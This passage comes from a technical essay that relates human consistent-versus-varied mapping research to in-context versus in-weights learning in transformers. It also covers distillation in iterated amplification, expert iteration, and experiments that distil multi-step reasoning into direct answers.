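The limit doesn't imply that varied mapping is impossible to master, because the probe and the list together always determine the answer. The difficulty is in using them together. With the 32 pictures in the 2014 study, a person needs to store only 32 responses under consistent mapping. Under varied mapping with lists of four, there are 35,960 possible lists, each with 32 possible probes, or about 1.15 million combinations. Nobody can memorise that many, but a person can answer by comparing the probe with the list.

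### Policy compression and description length

Two theories propose that people form habits partly because using information takes mental resources. Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Policy Compression*, measure the complexity of a policy by the average number of bits its actions reveal about the situation. A person with limited capacity seeks the most reward for a given number of bits. In the best such policy, the probability of an action *a* in a situation *x* is proportional to P(*a*) × exp(β*Q*(*x*, *a*)), where P(*a*) is how often the person takes that action overall, *Q* is the action's value in that situation, and β is larger when more bits are available. People therefore mostly repeat their usual actions when few bits are available, and adapt more to the situation as the number of bits increases.

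This measure doesn't separate the two mappings if the "situation" includes both the probe and the list. When half of the probes are old, a perfect policy has a complexity of one bit under either mapping, because the situation fully determines which of two equally common responses is correct. Under consistent mapping, the probe alone supplies that bit, but under fully varied mapping it supplies none of it, and the person has to combine the probe with the list. Policy compression therefore explains the effect of mapping only if we also assume that combining two sources takes more effort than reading one.

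*Understanding Dual Process Cognition via the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) includes the complexity of the rule itself in the theory. The minimum description length principle favours the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. The paper's system has two neural networks, a control network that chooses actions and a default network that learns to predict them. The control network is penalised for departing from the default network's predictions. The default network is penalised for its own complexity, so it tends to learn simple regularities and leave the exceptions to the control network.

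A table of 32 fixed responses is much shorter than a table of 1.15 million combinations, so this approach favours a default under consistent mapping. But "answer 'old' if the probe is on the list" is also a short rule for a system that can easily compare the probe with the list. Whether the default can learn the varied-mapping task therefore depends on both how easily its network can make that comparison and how often each item changes roles.

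## Fixed and changing labels in neural networks

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can easily compare a probe with a list. Attention heads in each layer determine how much each element of the input affects the processing of the others, so a transformer can compare one item with all the others at once. Whether it learns to do this depends on its training. Machine-learning researchers have studied this with a task in which labels either stay the same or change.

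They wanted to know where in-context learning comes from, not to test Schneider and Shiffrin's theory. Matching fixed labels with consistent mapping and changing labels with varied mapping is therefore an interpretation of their work.

### A task with two solutions

The task comes from Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. All the drawings of one character form a class, and each class has a number as its label. Training repeats these steps:

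1. The network receives eight images, each followed by its label. These pairs are the context.
2. It then receives a ninth image, the query, without a label.
3. In a single pass through its layers, it gives a probability to every possible label for the query.
4. Training compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the weights slightly.

The examples below are invented and use only two pairs.

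| Sequence | Fixed labels | Labels reassigned in each sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ж 17, Ω 4, query Ж: the answer is 17 | Ж 0, Ω 1, query Ж: the answer is 0 |
| 2 | Ω 4, Ж 17, query Ж: the answer is 17 | Ω 0, Ж 1, query Ж: the answer is 1 |
| 3 | Ω 4, Þ 5, query Ж: the answer is 17 | Ω 1, Þ 0, query Ж: nothing determines the answer |

With fixed labels, the network can either store "Ж is 17" in its weights or find Ж in the context and copy the number that follows. With reassigned labels, only copying works, and only if the context contains a Ж.

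Researchers had already trained networks on reassigned labels to teach them in-context learning. Language models learn to do this without being deliberately trained for it, and Chan and colleagues wanted to know why. They kept the labels fixed in most of their experiments and changed other properties of the data.

Training accuracy can't show which solution a network has learned, because both give the same answers. Chan and colleagues therefore used two tests with the weights frozen. In the in-context test, the network saw four examples each of two characters that were not in its training data, randomly labelled 0 and 1, and then had to label another example of one of them. They counted only which of the two labels the network rated more likely, so guessing would be right half the time. In the in-weights test, the network had to label a familiar character that kept its usual label but had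 no examples in the context, and guessing would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

### Which training data favour the context

Chan and colleagues first varied how often the context contained the answer. In sequences they call bursty, the query's class appeared three times among the eight pairs. A second class also appeared three times, so the network could not succeed by copying the most frequent label. In the other sequences, they drew the images at random. As the share of bursty sequences in training rose, networks did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weights test.

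Rare classes had a similar effect. With 90% of sequences bursty, raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. Chan and colleagues also raised the number to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the characters, with the same result. Networks with 1,600 classes had learned less in their weights even after the same number of encounters per class, so fewer encounters with each class do not fully explain the change.

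In the experiment closest to Schneider and Fisk's, each class had several possible labels. For each sequence, one label per class was chosen at random and kept throughout. In-context learning became stronger as the number of labels per class grew. If a class has *m* equally likely labels, a network that relies only on memorised labels can be right at most 1/*m* of the time, but one that uses the context can find the label that applies. Schneider and Fisk's students got no comparable benefit from the letters that kept changing roles.

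Networks also learned more from the context when they saw 20 people's drawings of each character than when they saw the same image every time. This surprised Chan and colleagues because varied drawings make the task harder, but the variation hampered memorising more than it hampered reading the context.

In these experiments all classes were equally common, and no network kept both abilities. Chan and colleagues then made some classes much more common than others, with the frequency of the class at rank *r* proportional to 1/*r*^*a*. When *a* was 1, which roughly matches word frequencies in natural languages, networks did well on the in-context test and also remembered the ten most common classes. With 12,800 classes and *a* equal to 1, those ten account for about 29% of all appearances and the rarest class for about one in 128,000. Networks did not memorise the rare classes at any value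 of *a*.

The combination was less reliable than it appears from the scores, because the networks trained with *a* = 1 could use the context but did not always do so. When Chan and colleagues counted every possible label instead of just 0 and 1, these networks did worse on the in-context test because they often gave a label that was not in the context.

In-context learning also depends on the network's design. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same data. These networks read a sequence one element at a time and carry a summary forward, and none of them scored above chance on the in-context test.

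### Labels that change in every sequence

To see what happens inside the network, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reduced the task to two pairs and a query, and the transformer to two layers of attention. The context always included the query's class. With fixed labels, the network quickly learned to read the context, using a well-known arrangement of attention heads:

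1. In the first layer, a head attends from each label to the image before it, so that the 17 now carries the information that it came after Ж.
2. In the second layer, another head attends from the query, also a Ж, to the label that carries matching information.
3. That head copies the label, 17, to the output.

This procedure does not depend on the number 17. If Ж has the label 1 in the next sequence, the same heads copy the 1.

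Singh and colleagues also reassigned the labels in every sequence, which is the closest equivalent to varied mapping. The error of networks trained this way stayed on a plateau for a long time, although networks with fixed labels had quickly found the same solution. In-context learning emerged more easily when memorising was also possible.

The explanation seems to be that the two layers are useful only together. To copy the right label, the network must find it with the second layer, which works only if the first layer has marked it. When Singh and colleagues took the second layer from a network trained on fixed labels and froze it in a new network, the new network learned the changing labels fast. Training on fixed labels had evidently helped to form a second layer that is also useful for changing labels.

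Under varied mapping, people can search from the start but gain little from practice. The network, by contrast, starts with no usable method and may take a long time to find one, but the method then works for any assignment of labels.

### Why reading the context can fade

Chan and colleagues noticed in 2022 that some networks relied on the context early in training and shifted towards their weights later. Singh and colleagues tracked this shift with a test that swaps the labels. If training always paired Ж with 17 and Ω with 4, the test context pairs Ж with 4 and Ω with 17. A network that uses the context should answer 4 for Ж, while one that relies on its weights should answer 17.

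Early in training, the network mostly answered 4. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it had both strategies and relied steadily more on memory. By the end, it always gave the old label. This resembles the reversal experiments, but people in those experiments kept practising after the change, while the network's weights stayed fixed during the test.

The network had learned which label went with each image, but it could answer reliably only when that label was in the context. When neither Ж nor 17 was in the context, its answers were barely better than chance. When 17 was present, even beside the wrong image, the network chose correctly about 99% of the time. The second layer had hardly changed and still copied a label from the context. But the first layer had stopped linking each label to the image before it, so the second layer now copied the label that had gone with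 the query in training.

A theory of why memory can win comes from Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*. (The first author is Bryan Chan, whereas Stephanie Chan led the 2022 work.) They model the network as a weighted average of two predictors:

prediction = *w* × (prediction from memory) + (1 − *w*) × (prediction from context)

The memory predictor uses only the query and learns a separate answer for each item. The context predictor averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to those whose images resemble the query. The weight *w* can differ from one input to another, and training moves it towards whichever predictor has had the lower loss. Loss here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a confident wrong answer produces a high loss.

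The memory predictor improves as an item recurs. With *C* possible labels, its loss after *n* encounters with an item is above the minimum by roughly ½(*C* − 1) × ln(*n*)/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. More training cannot bring the context predictor's loss below a certain level, because its average always gives a little weight to irrelevant labels.

Bryan Chan and colleagues plot these limits for ten labels, eight context pairs, and an item whose usual label is right 99.9% of the time. Their formulas give a minimum loss of about 0.010 for memory. For the context predictor, the loss is at least 0.028 if one of the eight labels is irrelevant, and at least 0.49 if seven are. Memory should therefore overtake context after about 2,000 encounters with the item when one label is irrelevant, but after only a few dozen when seven are. These figures are rough because the formula for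 memory leaves out smaller terms.

The same reasoning suggests that fading should not happen under fully varied mapping. If an item has two equally likely labels, a predictor that uses only the item cannot get its loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, however often the item appears. This is the one bit of uncertainty that remained for Schneider and Fisk's 10:10 letter. As long as the context reliably gives the answer, *w* should stay close to zero. The theory therefore predicts that networks will come to rely on memory for items with consistent labels and keep using the context for the rest.

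Experiments with small transformers agreed with several of the theory's predictions. Bryan Chan and colleagues used artificial data with five common and five rare classes, and put one example-label pair in the context. In-context learning faded sooner for the common classes, so for a while the network answered from memory for some classes and from context for others. In-context learning lasted longer with 95 rare classes, and it did not fade when they added enough noise to the images to make memorising unreliable.

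They also tested a real language model, Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion parameters. They trained it further on eight questions about where people live, including one whose answer was that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. Then they asked again, with a prompt saying that the person lived somewhere else, such as an invented city called Kjheergg. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, but the retrained model sometimes gave the memorised one. Eight questions are too few to estimate how often this happens in practice, but the result shows that a language model can give a stored answer even when the prompt contains the information it should use.

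The theory does not explain why networks in Singh and colleagues' task ended up using memory when using the context could in principle work equally well. The researchers suspected that matching the query to a different drawing of the same character was slightly harder than matching it to a label that never varied. When they made one of the context images an exact copy of the query, in-context learning persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer. This suggests that a network keeps using the context if doing so is quicker to learn than memory and no less accurate.

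### The cost of memorising

Fading also raises the question of why a network would learn to read the context first if memory eventually fits the training data better. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) propose in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that networks trade accuracy against complexity, much as in the minimum description length principle.

One of their tasks uses urns filled with balls of several types. The network receives a series of balls from one urn and has to predict the next. A *memorising predictor* has stored the mixture in every training urn and works out which urn best fits the balls so far. A *generalising predictor* allows for any mixture and estimates it from the counts. Both use the context, but only the generalising predictor can handle an unfamiliar urn. In their version of the label task, the memorising predictor corresponds to in-weights learning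 and the generalising predictor to in-context learning.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the preference for memorising as

η = γ*N*^(1−α) × Δ*L* − *P*

Here *N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data, and *P* is the penalty for its extra complexity. The numbers γ and α, and a third number inside *P*, come from fitting the model to networks' behaviour. The network should mostly generalise when η is negative and mostly memorise when η is positive. At the start of training, *N* is small and the penalty outweighs the first term. The first term then grows until η becomes positive.

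Setting η to zero gives the amount of training at which the switch occurs:

*N** = (*P* / (γΔ*L*))^(1/(1−α))

Adding more urns raises *P*, because the memorising predictor must store each one. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling *P*/Δ*L* would make the switch take four times as long. If there are so many urns that both predictors give nearly the same answers, Δ*L* approaches zero and the switch may never happen.

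The model predicted the networks' answers closely with only three fitted numbers for each setting. On a task of fitting straight-line relationships, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. However, Wurgaft and colleagues chose tasks in which two predictors describe nearly everything the network does. They also estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing computer code for it, which may not reflect how hard it is for a transformer to implement. Wider networks memorised more, as if complexity were penalised less in them, so the time of the switch in a small network is a poor predictor of when a large one will switch.

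### People on the same kind of task

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave a version of the label task to transformers and, across their experiments, to 530 people. Each person saw a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, with another picture in the middle. The correct digit was always three steps clockwise from the picture in the ring that matched the one in the middle. Nobody told participants the rule, but they received feedback after every trial, so they could either discover it or memorise a digit for each picture.

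Groups of 30 people trained with different distributions of pictures. One group saw all pictures equally often, while in the most skewed group a few pictures made up nearly all the trials. Both groups learned the training task, but their scores differed widely on tests with new pictures in the ring. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Learners and training | New pictures, rule needed | Familiar picture, memory needed |
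|---|---|---|
| People, equally common | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| People, most skewed | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| Transformers, equally common | About 100% | About chance |
| Transformers, most skewed | About 10% | Nearly 100% |

The results for people held up in a preregistered replication. Both people and transformers could learn both solutions from a training set that balanced repeated and varied examples. People did better when the varied examples came early, but transformers did not.

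Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield make the comparison with networks themselves, but it concerns repetition more than consistency. In every group, each picture was paired with the same digit throughout training, so no group practised under varied mapping. The accuracy scores also do not show whether using the rule became automatic, because someone who counts three steps round the ring on every trial can be accurate and still be using a controlled process.

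In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) liken in-context learning to working memory and in-weights learning to slow storage in long-term memory. They present the two as a way to explain dual-process theories with a single network. In 2022, Stephanie Chan's group had suggested that the weights correspond to the neocortex and the context to the hippocampus, which stores recent associations. The comparison between fixed labels and consistent mapping differs from both because it concerns how practice is arranged.

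Russin and colleagues argue that a network learns less in its weights when it can already solve a task from context. Training changes weights in response to errors, so the weights change little when the network gets the answer from its input. They describe a similar trade-off in people, who learn quickly when working memory can hold the answers but remember less later. In Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025), Frank explains that errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory.

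They tested the idea on tasks like Roeder and Ashby's, in which either one feature or a combination of two determines an item's category. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes what happened when the network could learn both from examples in its context and by changing its weights. The network had already learned to pick up one-feature rules from context. On a new task of this kind, with the examples grouped by category, it was almost perfect straight away, and its weights changed little. When the category depended on both features, it made many errors, and its weights changed to correct them. If the examples were grouped by category, learning category B then erased much of what it had learned about category A.

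People in the original study also learned rules better from grouped examples and the other categories better from mixed ones. But Russin and colleagues had already trained the network on one-feature rules with grouped examples, so its advantage on those tasks is not independent evidence about people. The simulation shows that one network can produce both patterns, but it doesn't establish that people learn this way.

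Their principle is compatible with the fading of in-context learning if using the context leaves a small error, because the slow weight changes this error causes could add up over millions of examples. Without such an error, the two would seem to conflict, since a network that uses the context successfully should never start memorising. Singh and colleagues' result with identical images fits this explanation, because in-context learning lasted when they removed a likely source of the error.

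### Reading a changing answer in one pass

The main difference from the human results is that a transformer can learn the rule "find the matching item and copy its label" and apply it in a single pass. The network can store this rule in its weights because the rule stays the same even though each item's label may vary. The input is the whole sequence, and the same sequence always requires the same output. This is the higher-order consistency that Fisk and colleagues described in people. A varied mapping from items to labels can therefore still produce a fast policy, as long as the input contains the information that determines the answer.

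The participants in the 1977 experiments also had the information they needed to answer, but according to Schneider and Shiffrin, they compared items one at a time. An attention head compares the query with every item in the context at once, so a model does not need more layers to handle a longer context.

A larger load may still make the rule harder for a transformer to learn or less accurate, even though it does not add steps. When Bryan Chan and colleagues put four pairs in the context instead of one, their network no longer learned to read the context if too few of the four were relevant. In their theory, each irrelevant label also raises the lowest loss that the context predictor can reach. All of this evidence comes from simple matching tasks, mostly with very small networks.

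The number of steps matters more when one lookup depends on the result of another. In Christiano and colleagues' table puzzle, finding where 5 ends up after 64 passes through the table could take 64 lookups in a row. Working out where every number goes after two passes, then after four, and so on takes only six rounds, but each round needs the result of the one before. A two-layer network probably cannot fit six such rounds into a single forward pass, even though its input contains the whole table.

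## Which steps of an amplified answer keep a consistent mapping

Unlike the table puzzle, many practical questions leave out information that the slow process used to answer them. Extra layers don't help, because the policy lacks that information, like a person who sees a K without knowing the memory set.

The idea that distillation needs a consistent mapping is an inference from the psychology. Christiano and colleagues don't make the connection, and nobody designed the experiments below to test it.

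### The condition

Let *q* be a question and *A* the amplified process, which consists of the overseer and the copies of the model that the overseer calls on. Distillation trains the fast policy on pairs (*q*, *A*(*q*)). The answer may depend on much more than *q*, although the notation shows only *q*, because the overseer can open a document, remember what the client wants, or get a different reply to a subquestion on a different day.

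Let *x* be everything in the fast policy's input, which may be the question alone or the question with some documents. The mapping is consistent for the fast policy if *A* gives the same amplified answer whenever *x* is the same, whatever else has changed.

The condition has to cover cases that never occur in training. If every question in the training set is different, no question appears with two answers, so any mapping looks consistent. Consistency depends on how *A* would answer if rerun on the same *x* with different background facts. A developer could estimate this by rerunning *A* on a sample of inputs, on different dates and with different overseers.

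The uncertainty that remains after seeing *x* has two parts. Let *Y* be the amplified answer, *C* the facts that *A* uses and *x* lacks, and U the average remaining uncertainty in bits. Then

U(*Y* | *x*) = [U(*Y* | *x*) − U(*Y* | *x*, *C*)] + U(*Y* | *x*, *C*)

Adding *C* to the input would remove the part in square brackets, but the rest would remain because separate runs of *A* can disagree.

### A late delivery

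Suppose a buyer asks whether a supplier broke a contract. The parts were due on 2 March and arrived on 26 March, after a strike at the port. The contract excuses a "reasonable" delay that the supplier could not prevent. The overseer finds the delivery clause, computes the delay and judges whether it was reasonable. The supplier then raises a new argument that the buyer moved the due date by changing the drawings in January.

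The delay is 24 calendar days or 18 working days, depending on how the contract defines a day. Suppose 70% of the contracts in training count calendar days. A policy that receives the dates without the contract does best by always answering "24", which is right 70% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.88 bits, and reading the definitions clause would remove it.

A question can leave out goals as well as facts. Christiano and colleagues discuss comparing two designs for a public transport system, which requires the overseer to decide which risks are acceptable and how to trade immediate costs against distant ones. They hope the model will learn these value judgments too. That seems possible if the judgments stay the same throughout training. If some clients care mostly about cost and others about speed, and the question omits the client's preference, the model can only learn the more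 common one.

Disagreement between runs does less damage than a missing fact. Suppose the input contains every relevant document, and *A* calls the delay reasonable in 80% of its runs. A policy that always answers "reasonable" agrees with a new run 80% of the time, whereas two runs of *A* agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Distillation can therefore make the answers more consistent than those of the process it copies. When a fact is missing from the input, always giving the most common answer causes errors, because "24" is wrong for the 30% of contracts that count working days.

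Rules also change. If a court narrows the meaning of "reasonable", the earlier training pairs still reflect the old meaning. The policy can distinguish old cases from new ones if its input includes the date and the current law. Otherwise it will tend to keep applying the old meaning, much as Shiffrin and Schneider's participants kept attending to the old targets after the reversal.

Finally, *A* itself changes during training, because the model inside it improves. The table leaves this aside and treats *A* as fixed.

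| Step | What the answer depends on | Is that in the fast policy's input? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivery clause | The contract | Yes, if someone supplies the contract | Distil |
| Compute the delay | Two dates and the contract's definition of a day | Yes, with the contract and the delivery record | Distil, or use a calculator |
| Judge whether the delay was reasonable | The cause, the current law, the custom of the trade and the overseer's standards | Partly | Distil for familiar causes, and deliberate when runs of *A* disagree |
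| Weigh the new argument | The argument, and evidence that nobody has looked for yet | The argument, but not the evidence | Deliberate |

The consistency condition alone doesn't determine how to treat the new argument. If the input included every email about the drawings, it might well determine *A*'s answer. But somebody has to find the emails first. And although a consistent mapping makes practice useful, few of the training cases are likely to resemble this one.

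### What extra context costs

Adding the contract to the input turns the first two steps from varied to consistent. Adding the current law and the buyer's written policy on late deliveries would settle part of the third step. The model can then rely on in-context learning for the details of each contract.

Doubling the length of a standard transformer's input roughly quadruples the comparisons it makes. Christiano and colleagues reduced this computation by splitting their model into one part that encoded the context and another that answered questions about it. They encoded each context once and reused the result for many questions, which made training about ten times faster. This would help a buyer with fifty questions about one contract much more than a buyer with a single question.

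Adding context also adds irrelevant material, which raised the context predictor's minimum error in Bryan Chan and colleagues' theory. And someone has to decide what to include. If an overseer spends an hour establishing that the strike ended on 13 March and then adds that date to the input, the fast policy spares the overseer only the final step.

### Board games

In some board games, everything that determines the best move is visible. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, made use of this in a method they called expert iteration, which Christiano and colleagues describe as very similar to their own. It works as follows:

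1. A neural network plays against itself to generate positions.
2. A slow tree search examines each position by playing out many possible continuations.
3. The network trains on pairs of positions and the search's conclusions.
4. The search uses the improved network to decide which moves to examine first, and the cycle repeats.

They tested it on Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Which moves win depends only on the position and the player to move, not on the order in which the stones were placed. The network had separate outputs for the two players, and the program read the outputs for the player whose turn it was.

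Even so, after training on 100,000 positions, the network's top-ranked move differed from the search's choice about 47% of the time. The search used 10,000 random continuations for each move, so two runs might well choose different moves of similar strength.

Anthony and colleagues compared two training targets. The first was the move the search chose. The second was the share of continuations the search spent on each move, so two nearly equal moves received nearly equal weight. The two networks had about the same error rate, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57% of games between them. After training on another 300,000 positions, that network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from.

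So a fast policy can differ from its teacher on many answers and still do about as well. Some of the 47% probably came from arbitrary choices between good moves, but Anthony and colleagues don't report how often two runs of the search agreed. Some of it must have been real error, since the extra positions made the network 120 points stronger. For the contract, the equivalent of the better target would be the share of runs that ended with the answer that the delay was reasonable. The policy would then learn that this was a close call, which a single run's answer would not show.

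Chess needs more context than Hex, because some of its rules depend on earlier moves as well as the pieces on the board. A player may castle only if the king and rook have not moved earlier in the game. The game is a draw if a position occurs three times, or if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. The best move can therefore differ between two boards that look identical.

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself, received this information as extra input. For chess, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) lists castling rights, the number of repetitions, the number of moves without progress and the last eight positions. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that a single position takes 21 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, 12 of which show the pieces, and that the usual eight-position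 history takes 119. This input may not all have been needed, because the 2017 paper also reports that training worked with many reasonable representations.

### The five puzzles of 2018

Christiano and colleagues' puzzles also met the consistency condition, but only because the model received the context along with the question. The last column below shows how many times the hand-written program that acted as the overseer was used during training.

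| Context | Question | Calls to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| A table sending each of 64 numbers to one of the same 64 | Where is 5 after 60 passes? | 7,000 |
| 64 definitions, some giving a value and others combining two earlier variables | What is the value of *x*? | 6,000 |
| The values of a function of six binary digits | What is the sum over all inputs that start with 0 and have 1 in fourth place? | 10,000 |
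| 64 points in several separate trees, with one labelled point in each | Which label belongs to the tree that contains *x*? | 20,000 |
| 64 points and 128 one-way links | How far is it from *s* to *t*? | 24,000 |

Without the table, the best guess in the first puzzle is that the number has returned to its starting value. For a random table, this guess is right in 12 cases out of 64 after 60 passes, and in 2 out of 64 after 61.

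The model received the whole context, while the overseer could only ask for isolated facts, such as where 5 goes in one pass, and always got a correct reply. The fast policy's input therefore contained everything the overseer's answer depended on. With a real contract, the answer could easily depend on information missing from that input, because a human overseer knows things about the client and the trade that nobody has written down.

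The puzzles also show that an answer can be consistent even when the steps leading to it vary. To find the distance from *s* to *t*, the overseer asks for the first point on a shortest route. If two routes tie, either first point is correct and the choice may vary between runs, but the distance is the same. The model still had to learn to name a first point because the overseer relied on it, but any point on a shortest route would do.

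The overseer's method included random choices in the last two puzzles, which also needed the most calls. These inconsistent steps may have made the method harder to imitate. But the method was also more complicated for these two puzzles than for the others, so we can't tell from the numbers whether inconsistency or complexity explains the extra calls.

### When the amplified process keeps improving

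*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one version of iterated amplification as repeatedly training a model *M* to imitate Amp(*M*), a human answering questions with *M*'s help. Because *M* helps produce the answers it is trained to imitate, each update to *M* can change those answers.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) compares this to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used 1,600 steps of search to choose each move and trained its network to predict the choice. The search improved as the network did, so in Christiano's words the network "chases this moving target". Training of this kind heads towards a fixed point, where further search no longer changes the network's answer and the mapping would have stopped drifting.

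In the 2018 puzzles, the overseer's program returned a question mark when the model's replies were contradictory or inconclusive. The same question could therefore have "?" as its target early in training and a number later. Christiano and colleagues used each training pair only about ten times, then discarded it. They also had the overseer consult an average of recent versions of the model, taken over about 1,000 rounds of training, instead of the latest version. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

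Another remedy is to keep old cases and replace their answers. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learned how each game works. In a variant called Reanalyze, the program searched stored positions again with its latest network. It used the new search results as the target for its choice of move in 80% of updates.

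The technique has lasted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sums up the idea as "stored data are not frozen labels" and presents it as one of the main reasons MuZero-style systems can learn from limited data.

Old answers are not always harmful, though. Anthony and colleagues compared a network trained on only the latest 243,000 expert moves with one trained on all the moves so far. The second seemed slightly stronger, even though some of its targets came from weaker versions of the search. If *A* improves gradually, most of its old answers remain roughly right, whereas a reversal like Shiffrin and Schneider's makes every old response wrong.

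A new court ruling falls in between, because it changes the answer in some cases but not others. A developer could rerun *A* on the stored cases under the new rule and replace the answers that changed. This takes a full round of deliberation for each case and works only if the files contain everything *A* needs to decide the case again.

A stable answer can also be wrong. An amplified process could settle on a mistaken reading of "reasonable" and repeat it every time, so that the mapping was consistent but the fast policy learned the mistake. In Hex or Go, the rules determine who has won, so the search eventually reaches a result that doesn't depend on the network's estimates. OpenAI describes this as the difference between expert iteration, which reinforces an existing training signal, and amplification, which has to build one. In the comments on his post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo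 Zero is better grounded than amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments.

### Consistent answers that are hard to distil

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, proposed three projects to follow the 2018 experiments: applying the method to high-school mathematics, training a model on the internal steps of computer programs, and letting a system vary how much computation it spends on a problem. They were not working on the projects themselves and hoped to interest other researchers.

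The mathematics problems are useful here because each question contains everything that determines its answer. One example defines *g*(*y*) = *y* − 2 and *f*(*x*) = *x* × *g*(*x*) + 3*x*³, and asks for the derivative of *f* at *x* = 1. An overseer could split this into three parts:

1. Write *f* as a single polynomial, 3*x*³ + *x*² − 2*x*.
2. Differentiate it to get 9*x*² + 2*x* − 2.
3. Put in *x* = 1 to get 9.

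The answer is 9 no matter who asks or when. Yet Evans and colleagues report that the best model in an earlier study, a transformer trained directly on such questions and answers, got only 76% right on problems like those in training. It got 50% right on problems with quantities outside the training range. The model was tiny by today's standards, so we can't infer from these scores how well a current one could do. But missing information can't explain the errors, so a consistent mapping is not enough for distillation to succeed.

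Evans and colleagues make the same point with multiplication. An overseer can split 8 × 17 into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7, and larger products into many more pieces. They say that a small, simple network cannot learn to multiply large whole numbers in a single call, even when trained on correct answers. They also don't expect any model to reproduce every large tree of subquestions in a single call. They suggest falling back on the amplified process when the single-call answer is likely to be wrong.

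Counting the working days between two dates is one of the most consistent steps in the contract case, but a network that has to answer at once may still miscount. The same goes for the complicated arithmetic that Booch and colleagues mention. The product of 384 and 19 is always 7,296, so the mapping is as consistent as that of 6 × 7. People know 6 × 7 by heart because it keeps coming up, but they may meet 384 × 19 only once and have to work it out in several steps that build on one another.

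## Attempts to train multi-step reasoning into direct answers

Working through the steps every time is slow and expensive, so several groups have tried to train language models to give the same answers without them. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, gave the distillation step an early and fairly direct test at Meta. They compare distillation to a driver who learns the route to work until it needs no thought, but consistent mapping plays no part in their account. Their method works as follows:

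1. A language model answers each question by a slow method, usually several times.
2. The researchers keep the answer on which the runs agree and drop the question if there isn't one.
3. They throw away the intermediate text.
4. They train the same model to give the kept answer directly from the question.

Training doesn't require known correct answers, because the slow runs supply the targets. The model was Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model with 70 billion weights. Unlike Christiano and colleagues' cycle, this cycle ran only once and involved no overseer.

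### Four slow methods

In Rephrase and Respond, the model rewrites the question in more detail and then answers it. Yu and colleagues used it for two puzzles. In one, the model gives the last letters of two words (for "Edgar Bob", the answer is "rb"). In the other, it works out which way up a coin is after several people have flipped it or left it alone. In System 2 Attention, the model rewrites the input without opinions and irrelevant details, which helps with trivia questions that come with a biased hint.

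In Branch-Solve-Merge, a model judges which of two chatbot responses is better. It lists criteria, scores the responses on each one separately and averages the scores, which makes this method the closest of the four to amplification. The last method, chain of thought, was used on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Slow method and task | Direct answer | Slow method | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
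| Rephrase and Respond, last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase and Respond, coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| System 2 Attention, trivia with a biased hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, responses like those in training | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, a different set of responses | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% |
| Chain of thought, school mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

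The two Branch-Solve-Merge rows show how often the model agreed with human judges, and the other rows show accuracy. Except in mathematics, the distilled model did about as well as the slow method or better, while generating far fewer tokens (words or parts of words). Branch-Solve-Merge generated about 2,100 tokens per judgement, compared with four for the distilled model.

The successful cases seem to involve a slow step that is the same for every question. When Yu and colleagues added short clarifications such as "Flip means reverse" to the coin questions, direct accuracy rose from 56% to 67%, about half of the gain from rephrasing. The same clarification applies to every coin question. Ignoring the hint in a trivia question is also something a model can learn once and apply to all such questions, whereas each mathematics problem needs its own chain of calculations. This is an interpretation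 of the results, since the experiments didn't vary how much the slow steps had in common.

More than half of the improvement on the last-letter task did not depend on the slow method. As a control, Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, using the same agreement filter, and accuracy rose from 30% to 69.5%. The same control brought no improvement on coin flips, so the rephrasing did matter there.

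### Why agreement selects for consistency

Suppose the slow method runs eight times on each question, and a question passes if at least five runs give the same answer. The chance of passing depends on how often the method gives its most common answer. The figures below are calculated on the assumption that no other answer appears in five or more runs.

| Share of runs giving the most common answer | Chance that the question passes |
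|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 30% | 6% |

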